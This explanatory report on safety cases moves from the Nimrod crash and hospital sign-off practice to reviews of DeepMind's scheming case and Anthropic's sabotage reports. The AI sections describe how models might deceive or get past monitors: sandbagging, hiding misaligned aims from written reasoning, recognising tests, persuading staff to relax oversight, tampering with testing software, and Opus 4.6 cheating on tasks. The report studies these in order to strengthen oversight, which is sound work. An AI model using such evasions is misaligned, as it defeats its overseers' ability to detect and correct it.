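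They add that supervising a model's review is a different job from reviewing the case, and nobody knows how well people supervise such reviews. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the 2026 paper with the claim about a company's coding agent, suggests testing this by giving people plausible but logically flawed AI output and seeing whether they object. For now, a hospital could reasonably use a model to suggest doubts for a human reviewer to investigate. If the model raises no doubts, the hospital should not treat that as evidence that the case is sound.

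### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, recalls that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. In his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he judged that the fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review also found that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part.

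The top claim of the aircraft's safety case was that the type was acceptably safe to operate and maintain in specified contexts. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems carried out the hazard analysis, a Ministry of Defence project team was responsible for the case, and QinetiQ, a separate defence company, acted as independent adviser.

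BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. One of these was H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot-air duct. The analysts had listed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft but had not properly assessed it. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the other parties the impression that it had finished the work and that they could sign it off.

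QinetiQ could have stopped this. The review found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, had sent a poorly briefed person to the crucial meeting, and had supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. The project team had not read the reports carefully. According to the London Review of Books piece, the review criticised the wing commander who signed off the case for failing to check it carefully. The project team later took over the remaining hazards and classed H73 as tolerable.

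Nobody read the reports, although the review arrangement looked strong, with an analyst, a customer and an adviser in three separate organisations. QinetiQ, the adviser, was independent of BAE Systems, the analyst, and could have asked for the reports. Just counting the unresolved hazards would have shown a reader that the work was unfinished.

The Nimrod Review also blames the conditions in which these people worked. Between 1998 and 2006 the ministry cut resources while demands on the fleet grew. When the review appeared, QinetiQ asked for time to read it, and BAE Systems replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). The cause may never be settled, but the safety case would have been defective even if the aircraft had not caught fire.

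Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but changing them. Risktec reports that he wanted the organisations that operate the equipment to write their own, and wanted to rename them "Risk Cases". He also proposed that a case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) noted that December that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a system of "duty holders", named people who answer personally for risks to life. The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8*, the current regulation, still requires an "Air System Safety Case".

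### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format contributes to failures like this. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Leveson would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

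The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is some evidence that confirmation bias can affect safety cases. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes a widespread assumption that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, which turned the safety case into a documentation exercise. The analysts did record the hazard that mattered, but nobody worried about it. Confirmation bias may explain why, though haste and cost-cutting explain it too.

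Defenders of assurance cases reply that an author can build the search for faults into the case. Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 both do this with defeaters, though an author who believes in the system may list weak ones. Defenders can also point out that the alternatives have the same problem. An inspector with a checklist may look for signs of compliance, and an analyst looking for hazards may stop after finding what seems like enough.

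Leveson also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. The replies above offer better methods but no data. Her objection is still a good reason to have different people argue for and against the system. The hospital could ask its reviewer to write the best case she can that more than 1 summary in 400 is incomplete, and pay her the same whether or not she succeeds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has useful questions for the reviewer to start from, such as whether the people who wrote the safety case left out awkward facts, made the argument work only by narrowing the system it covers, or smoothed over disagreement among experts.

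### A signature is a decision

A review ends with findings, and someone must then decide how to respond. In sign-off, a named person accepts the case and its remaining risk on behalf of an organisation, which permits staff to use the system.

The signer needs the authority to stop the system as well as to start it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee*, the chair of the safety committee on a British defence project should hold formally delegated responsibility for safety, with its limits set out in a letter. The committee should make decisions only when certain people are present, including the designer, a customer representative and the author of the safety case report.

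Signing a document does not always mean accepting a risk. An older Ministry of Defence procedure defines agreeing to a document as confirming that, as far as the signatory knows, it fairly represents the current situation. At the hospital, the reviewer signs a statement of what she checked, and the medical director signs the decision to use the tool. The legal consequences depend on the country and the contracts, but the director's signature does not normally release anyone else from responsibility. The supplier is still responsible for its product, and doctors are still responsible for the summaries they sign.

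It is tempting to list the director's signature as evidence, since she is senior and careful. The argument would then go in a circle:

- The summaries are complete enough, because the medical director accepted the case.
- The medical director accepted the case because it shows that the summaries are complete enough.

Probability gives the same answer. Let E be everything in the case and S the event that the director signs. If her decision depends only on E, and perhaps on things unrelated to the summaries, such as the launch date, then

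P(claim | E and S) = P(claim | E).

The approver's signature adds nothing for anyone who has read the assurance case. If she knows something that isn't in the case, perhaps because she has watched doctors sign summaries at night, her observations are evidence and belong in the case, where a reviewer can examine them.

People who can't read the case may still learn something from the director's signature, but only as much as the director's record justifies. Suppose an outsider thinks the case has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and the director signs 95 per cent of sound cases and 80 per cent of unsound ones. The signature then raises the outsider's confidence only to 54 per cent. Further signatures help even less if the people signing relied on each other. Three organisations supported the Nimrod case, but only one of them had done the analysis.

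### Which doubts the signer can accept

The hospital has never observed doctors on night shifts, and the director has to decide whether it can live with that. Suppose doctors sign a tenth of all summaries at night. If they are too tired to repair any incomplete drafts, the limit for those summaries is 1 in 200, and the limit for all summaries is

0.9 × 1/400 + 0.1 × 1/200 = 0.00275,

or about 1 in 364. That is worse than the 1 in 400 in the top claim, so she can't accept this doubt and leave the claim as it is. She can raise the limit, send someone to observe the night shifts, or keep the tool off at night. She chooses to keep it off at night.

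The doubt about the grading guide is harder to deal with, because nobody can quantify what the guide still leaves out. Assurance 2.0 requires the team to show that the remaining doubt is manageable, and it can't. The director may decide that the tool's benefit justifies a six-month trial anyway. If so, the record should state that she is accepting a risk nobody has measured, so that later readers don't assume the evidence covered it.

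### Does the signer understand the case?

The director can make such choices only if she understands the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, proposes checking this by having the decision-maker write a short assurance case about herself, whose top claim is that she understands enough to make this decision. She has to show that she understands the safety argument, the system in its setting, and the decision and its consequences. She also has to show that she understands why this is the right decision to be considering, because otherwise she might give a good answer to the wrong question.

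For each of these, the paper devises tests of five abilities. The table paraphrases some of them.

| Ability | Question or task | How to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Which claims matter to your decision, and which could you remove without changing it? | The project group agrees with the list |
| Explain | Describe the system and its risks to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can correctly restate the hazards and controls |
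| Predict | An expert makes six changes that you have not seen, such as halving the capacity of the human overseers. Which claims weaken each time? | At least five answers are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find the errors that somebody has planted in an analysis of the system | You find and explain all of them |
| Revise | You trusted the technical team about a risk and learn that they did not understand it either. What happens to your decision? | You assess your own answer |

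The signer also lists what she does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. She may rely on someone else's understanding if she records why that person deserves her trust. If she can't give a reason and the gap in her understanding matters to the decision, she has to close the gap or decline to decide. Under this rule, the officer who signed for the Nimrod would have had to write down what he was relying on QinetiQ for, and why.

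Four people tried the method over 12 weeks by playing roles at an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They wrote the tests, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass make better decisions. Some of the pass criteria are weak, particularly where signers mark their own answers. Filling in the list of gaps did expose a problem when one participant recorded that he or she did "not at all" understand where the 1 in 10,000 figure in the top claim came from, and that the decision depended on it.

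The hospital's reviewer could similarly ask the medical director what 748 clean drafts would show if clinicians had caught only half of the planted omissions, instead of 80 per cent. The limit would be about 1 in 125 for drafts and about 1 in 250 for signed summaries. The director doesn't need to do the arithmetic in her head, but if she expects the limit to stay at 1 in 400, she isn't ready to sign. A perfect score on these tests belongs in the sign-off record and not among the evidence for the top claim, because her understanding would not make the summaries any better.

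### A sign-off record for the discharge summaries

The director's record might read as follows.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | The adult medical wards may use the drafting tool from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. from 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027. Doctors write summaries themselves at night. |
| Basis | Version 4 of the assurance case and the independent reviewer's report, both attached |
| Authority | The medical director, under the board's delegation for clinical safety, with power to withdraw the tool at any time |
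| What I examined myself | The top claim, the argument, the list of doubts and 20 drafts with their records |
| What I took on trust | The statistics, which the reviewer recalculated; the supplier's account of its model, which nobody here could check |
| Doubts I accept | The grading guide may omit facts that the next clinician needs. Nobody has measured this risk. I accept it for six months because we will telephone 50 receiving clinicians each month and ask what was missing. |
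| Doubts I do not accept | Doctors may fail to repair drafts at night. The tool stays off at night until we have observed them. |
| Disagreement | One family doctor on the review panel wanted a smaller trial on two wards first. Her reasons are attached. |
| When I will withdraw the tool | Two complaints in a month about the same kind of omission, or any change to the model that we have not examined |
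| What this signature means | I have decided to accept the remaining risk. Nobody should cite my decision as evidence that the summaries are complete. |

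## Published cases for language models and what reviewers found

The hospital's case is invented, so it was easy to give it a precise claim and a reviewer with full access to the wards. Both have been harder to achieve in real cases.

### A voice agent for cataract patients

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) presents an ethics assurance case for Dora, a voice agent that telephones patients, most often after cataract surgery. Dora asks about their symptoms, interprets their answers with software based on a pre-trained language model, and recommends whether they should see a clinician. Twelve National Health Service trusts had commissioned Dora by the time the paper appeared.

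The top claim in the assurance case for Dora was that using it for its intended purpose is ethically acceptable. The argument for this claim used PRAISE, the York pattern based on ethical principles, which was worked through in four workshops.

The evidence was strongest for patients and hospitals. In one study, an ophthalmologist who did not know Dora's recommendations assessed the same patients. Dora flagged 94 per cent of those the ophthalmologist was concerned about (confidence interval 85 to 98 per cent), so it could be missing as many as 15 per cent. Of 1,015 consecutive calls in routine use, patients completed 742, and 445 of those patients then needed no appointment. In another study, 170 patients with a mean age of 76 gave Dora a median of 9 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it. These results provide little evidence about the patients who did not complete the other 273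 calls.

The team found much less evidence about clinicians. Doctors freed from routine calls might do more skilled work, or they might see only difficult cases and burn out sooner. Hospitals choose to use Dora, so individual clinicians can't refuse it. Clinicians can also do little to intervene once Dora has its list of patients. Kaas and colleagues warned that clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

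Nobody outside the project reviewed the case. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, and the team planned to involve patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later. The team provisionally concluded that no group clearly bore an unfair share of the risk, provided that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue". It did not decide whether they were undue, so it had not established the top claim. The workshops still produced practical suggestions, such as offering patients a call from a person and settling who is responsible when Dora is wrong. York researchers have since built PRAISE into the BIG argument.

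### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They claimed that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way when used inside the company. Because the claim was about the model's ability, they did not have to show what its aims were, which is harder.

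The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with unintended aims) needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind set the high threshold for stealth by comparing the model with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to succeed.

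DeepMind's evidence for the second premise was five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests covered skills such as hiding an action or getting past a monitor. The awareness tests checked whether the model could notice and use facts about its own setup. Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests.

### The outside review

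*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield helped create, so the paper's favourable view of it is not independent. DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

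The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other. Then they followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, but they struggled to work out what the argument was about.

| What a claim needs | What DeepMind provided | The reviewers' difficulty |
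|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model's public documentation cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory | The case may have supported a release or may have been research |
| Property | No definition of "severe harm" | They had to write their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |
| System | "AI model X" | This could be the model alone or the model with tools, memory and monitors |
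| Setting | "Internal deployment" | This could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Period | The near future | DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking |

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is also broader than the one in the text: it covers severe harm of any kind, not only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that this was deliberate. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, which makes oversight even more important to the argument.

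The reviewers therefore looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither event required exceptional stealth. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both events were also accidents, and DeepMind could argue that deliberate sabotage is easier to catch, but it would need evidence for this because a saboteur can make a harmful change look like an honest mistake.

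The reviewers also doubted that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth. A prompt might contain facts about the model's surroundings that it would otherwise have to work out. A persuasive model might talk staff into relaxing oversight without hiding anything. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both.

### How much the tests proved

For each claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the stealth results gave "moderate" support to the narrow claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness.

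The gap arises because the results have other explanations. A model may fail a test of awareness because it stops early or uses tools badly. It may also do better in deployment, where it has other tools and can build up information over many sessions, whereas most of DeepMind's tests lasted a single session.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests also followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each result is twice as likely from a model that lacks situational awareness as from one that has it. Eleven independent results would together favour the claim that the model lacks it by 2¹¹, or about 2,000 to 1, but three would favour it by only 8 to 1.

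Similarly, only two of the five stealth tests provided much support for DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth, but the result is relevant to how far people can be trusted to oversee a model.

The reviewers did not publish numerical scores, because the evidence overlapped and the inputs would have been highly subjective. The two who did the weighing said it forced them to examine the evidence carefully, but its outputs were not directly useful.

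### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

The first criticism concerns the use of test results. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out, so its results establish only a minimum for Gemini's abilities, and the argument needs a maximum. The tests for strategic awareness are also circular, because a model with even a modest amount of it would have the means and a motive to fail them. The reviewers also make the familiar point that testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, though DeepMind had not set a target failure rate.

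The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. A model works faster than an employee and can produce more than people can read. Many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. Companies save money by checking less, and staff may become less careful as they get used to good results. If AI systems also help write the monitoring software, oversight partly depends on the systems it is supposed to check.

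The third counter-case argues that product evidence is not enough without process evidence. The reviewers give four reasons:

- Developers update models continually, so without controls on changes, a result for one version may not apply to the next.
- The testing software may be faulty, and a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with it.
- Managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure unless someone has the authority to stop them.
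- The people who run the tests may lack the necessary skills, or work in an organisation that discourages bad news.

As an example of the last problem, the reviewers cite DeepMind's admissions that its human baselines should be taken with "a pinch of salt" and that some thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary".

DeepMind had anticipated many of these objections. Its paper listed possible flaws, including poor testing methods, noisy comparisons with people and weaker oversight of AI than of employees, but DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the resulting risks nor explained why they were acceptable, which leaves the case incomplete under Assurance 2.0.

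The review has limits too. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though it may have been only research. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before. They completed one round of comments and ran out of time to develop several points, including the objection that a model may be able to scheme partially. Their findings about wording and logic are the most secure, because anyone can check them against the published text. Their findings about missing hazard records and risk targets are weaker, because DeepMind may have these documents but not have published them. The reviewers showed that DeepMind's argument did not rule out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they did not show that the model could cause it. They attribute the gaps in the case to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

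### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic gave its reviewers much more access. Its first report of this type, published in October 2025, covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's safety policy. Anthropic (2025) adds that the report was not yet "load-bearing" under that policy.

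The claim was that the risk from the language models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. The argument went through nine routes to catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models, and gave reasons why each was unlikely. Three general claims supported it:

- Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
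- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The evidence included tests of ability, audits of the model's behaviour, observations of models in use and descriptions of the company's safeguards.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the non-profit evaluation group METR says Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample test data and answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. It managed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective training compute had grown between models.

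One question on the checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. If developers penalise a model for writing about misbehaviour, it may learn to leave the topic out of its written reasoning and misbehave anyway. Anthropic at first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reviewer who saw only the published document would probably not have discovered this, because the company was itself mistaken about its training.

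METR agreed that the risk was very low but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third general claims. It thought a model could keep misaligned aims out of its written reasoning, or recognise a test, without needing to reason about either. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how it decided which acts of sabotage were too complex for Opus 4.

Anthropic tried to show that its audits worked by having auditors examine models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The hospital used the same idea when it planted omissions in drafts. METR objected that the behaviours trained into Anthropic's models were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them showed little about whether auditors would catch subtle or rare ones.

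An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time by considering eight routes to catastrophe and making four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the reasoning behind each claim and records whether METR agreed with it.

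| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| The company's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
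| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

The second claim depends on the third. The assessment found nothing, but this is evidence about the model's goals only if the assessment would have found a problem had there been one. METR doubted that it would. Models can often tell that a test scenario is artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected Opus 4.6's behaviour.

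METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how well the models complete long tasks, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because the equipment and the method for detecting cheating differed between the two models. None of the behaviour was severe, but METR took it as a sign that other problems might have gone unnoticed.

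METR's other major objection concerned the claim that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic based this claim mainly on a staff survey, in which none of the 16 participants ultimately thought the model could be made to do that work within three months. Three had initially called it likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. The survey lacked the safeguards for expert estimates described earlier, such as private second answers or calibration questions.

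METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence for a reviewer to use, but it doesn't exist before a release. It is also weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic, where a model might have access that members of the public do not.

METR began its review on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic responded with a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of the significant issues, it had asked Anthropic to state more clearly, and in testable form, which abilities sabotage would require. METR did not drop its objections about artificial tests and the staff survey.

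### What access costs

Anthropic's private answers settled several of METR's objections but sometimes raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one of its own experiments, which tested whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but thought it slightly more likely that the rest of the report contained undiscovered errors.

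In return for this access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and in 2026 Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction was to one minor issue, which METR reworded to reveal less about the model's training. But readers can't know what METR would have published about a developer that was less willing to accept criticism. METR says it wants future agreements to cover redactions only. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could publish what they liked, but they spent much of their time reconstructing information that the company could have given them.

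The two groups also answered different questions. METR judged whether the risk was low, using everything it knew, including its own tests and the weeks of public use. DeepMind's reviewers judged whether the written argument justified its conclusion. An argument can fail to justify a true conclusion, so METR's agreement and the DeepMind reviewers' criticism do not show that Anthropic's model is safer than DeepMind's.

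### Later reports

METR addressed the second question in May 2026, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting. As METR (2026) summarises it, Anthropic claimed that there is very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR again criticised the reliance on a staff survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that the argument left out the period before full automation, when AI could substantially speed up AI research while people still did part of the work.

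The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model for which Anthropic had already published a separate assessment in April. That assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), covers how the company monitored the model's training and specific abilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that a monitor can't read. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for its earlier models. Three days after publication, it corrected the document to make clear that its staff had attacked only one key component of the training monitor to look for weaknesses. Testing one component gives much weaker evidence that the full system works, so readers who relied on the first version would have had too much confidence in the monitor.

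Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose, but adds that this is reassuring only if the company has not left out the worst.

METR has also tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. It ran a pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary. Such an assessment can cover the oversight and working practices that DeepMind's reviewers could not see.

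### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI uses the term without the engineering methods behind it. This work often cites the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation as a reason to use them for AI. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is a reason to do so only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods.

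They find several departures from those methods, mainly the reliance on tests of a finished model. Engineers in established industries start a safety case when development begins and use it to decide what to change. A team that starts writing just before release can report hazards but has missed the chance to remove them through design, for example by changing the training data so that the model never learns how to make a weapon.

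They also object to a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments about an organisation's training and culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue the reverse is more plausible, because a powerful system that nobody fully understands depends more on the people around it. They also criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid such standards.

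The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They say Greenblatt's complaint applies to documents that teams write at the end to confirm a decision, which safety engineers have long criticised as "paper safety".

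The critique fits some of the published cases better than others. DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests of a finished model, and much the same objection appears in the third counter-case. But Anthropic's reports include evidence about development. For Opus 4.6, the company scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward seeking power. The scan failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, and people then did a basic check of those.

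Developers of language models can reply that the way they trained a model is weak evidence of what it learned. Nobody can calculate how removing a set of documents from the training data will affect a model's willingness to deceive. Tests of the finished model have faults, but they examine the system that people will use. METR's review supports part of this reply. METR found significant issues in Anthropic's argument from training because the argument concentrated on reinforcement learning (training by reward), while misaligned goals might also come from other stages of training.

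The reply works for decisions about training but not for the rest of the development process. A developer does not need a theory of how models learn to record which version it tested, keep the model away from the testing software or give someone the authority to delay a release. Without evidence of these steps, the test results are in doubt. The reply is also no reason to trust the tests more. If neither the training nor the tests can show that a model lacks harmful aims, the developer should make a narrower claim.

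Safety cases may also be useful for AI even if aviation's record with them doesn't carry over. DeepMind wrote down its premise that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness, so its reviewers could challenge it. If the company had published only Gemini's test scores, outsiders would have had to guess why it thought those scores were good enough.

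## Keeping the case valid when the model changes

DeepMind's reviewers warned that a result for one version of a model may not apply to the next. The hospital's medical director shares this concern and has promised to withdraw the drafting tool after any unexamined change to the model. If the supplier announces a new version, engineers can rerun their tests of the filter overnight, but the clinicians, who catch 80 per cent of omissions, would have to read 748 new drafts, plus about 373 more for patients on ten or more medicines. At 20 minutes a draft, this would take one person ten weeks of full-time work. The trial of signing doctors, the independent review and the director's decision would follow. A single clinician could not keep up if the supplier released a new version every two months.

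*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, from the US Department of Defense, makes any declaration of assurance depend on continuing work to maintain it. Developers revalidate the system at intervals or after particular events. The hospital needs to do both, because evidence can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. By April, for example, the wards may be using drugs that did not exist when the clinicians read their sample.

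### What each change invalidates

Most changes invalidate only some of the evidence. The table works through six of them.

| Change | Clinicians' readings of drafts | Trial of signing doctors | Software tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Lost | Doubtful, because the new model's omissions may be harder to spot | Rerun |
| Prompt now limits drafts to one page | Lost | Doubtful, because doctors may read short drafts differently | Rerun |
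| Search tool now covers community pharmacy records | Lost, because there is more to omit | Doubtful, because doctors have more to check | Rerun |
| New discharge policy for the model to follow | Lost, and the grading guide may need revision first | Still valid if the drafts look much the same | Rerun |
| New group of junior doctors | Still valid | Lost | Still valid |
| Tool extended to surgical wards | Valid for medical wards only | Valid for medical wards only | Rerun with surgical records |

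Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on such changes in February 2026. One of its examples was NHS Safe Summarisation, a language-model tool that summarises patients' notes for clinicians. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which is not official policy, delegates thought that nobody can judge how significant a change is from its technical details alone. For example, moving a decimal point on a screen is a tiny change to the software but could endanger a patient. Delegates also agreed that many minor updates can add up to a different product, but were unsure when that should trigger a reassessment.

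### Tracing claims to versions

In change impact analysis, engineers start from the component that changed, find all the evidence that depends on it, and then find the claims that depend on that evidence. They can do this only if they have recorded which version each piece of evidence came from.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim, containing an identifier, a description, a metric, the measured value, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim applies. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that will almost certainly change if the file does. Software can therefore detect that a test result belongs to an older file and block the release. In 2024, researchers proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI, also to keep the argument up to date as the system changes.

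Automating updates to a safety case is risky because a faulty rule could overstate the system's robustness without anyone noticing. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if a tied vote counts as a failure, the pair succeeds only when both models do, which could be as little as 40 per cent of the time.

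Zhao would also replace human approval with an automatic gate. For the hospital, a gate could check that clinicians have rated the new version and that the director has signed, and block the release otherwise, but it could not do the rating. Until the clinicians finish, the subclaim about complete drafts is again marked "addressed, not established" in the hospital's ledger.

Engineers may also argue that some evidence still applies after a change, for example because the new version only fixes a security fault. This is a new claim that needs its own support. A supplier's release note is weak support if the supplier has not tested the model on discharge summaries.

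### Reusing earlier judgements

The hospital can reduce the work by having clinicians, when they first read a patient's record, list every item that the next clinician needs. A new model makes their verdict on the old draft obsolete, but the list still applies because what the next clinician needed to know has not changed. The hospital can store the 748 records as they stood, together with the lists, and have each new version draft summaries from the records. A language-model grader can then check whether the listed items appear in each summary, a narrow task that such graders do well.

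This works less well over time. If engineers adjust the prompt until all 748 records pass, the result will be weak evidence of how the system performs on other patients. A new model may also fail in a way that the lists do not cover, for instance by mentioning a drug that the doctors have stopped but listing it as current.

Clinicians therefore still need to read some new drafts after each update. If they read 100 and find no omissions, they can conclude only that fewer than about 1 draft in 27 is incomplete. A small sample can expose a bad update quickly, but it cannot re-establish a limit of 1 in 200. If the supplier still offers the old version, the hospital should keep using it until the clinicians have finished.

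### Triggers and monitoring

A trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that reopens a claim. Choosing triggers before the launch makes it harder for people who like the tool to explain away a bad sign later. The hospital might use these triggers.

| Trigger | Claim it reopens | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's version number changes | Every claim about the drafts | Turn the tool off |
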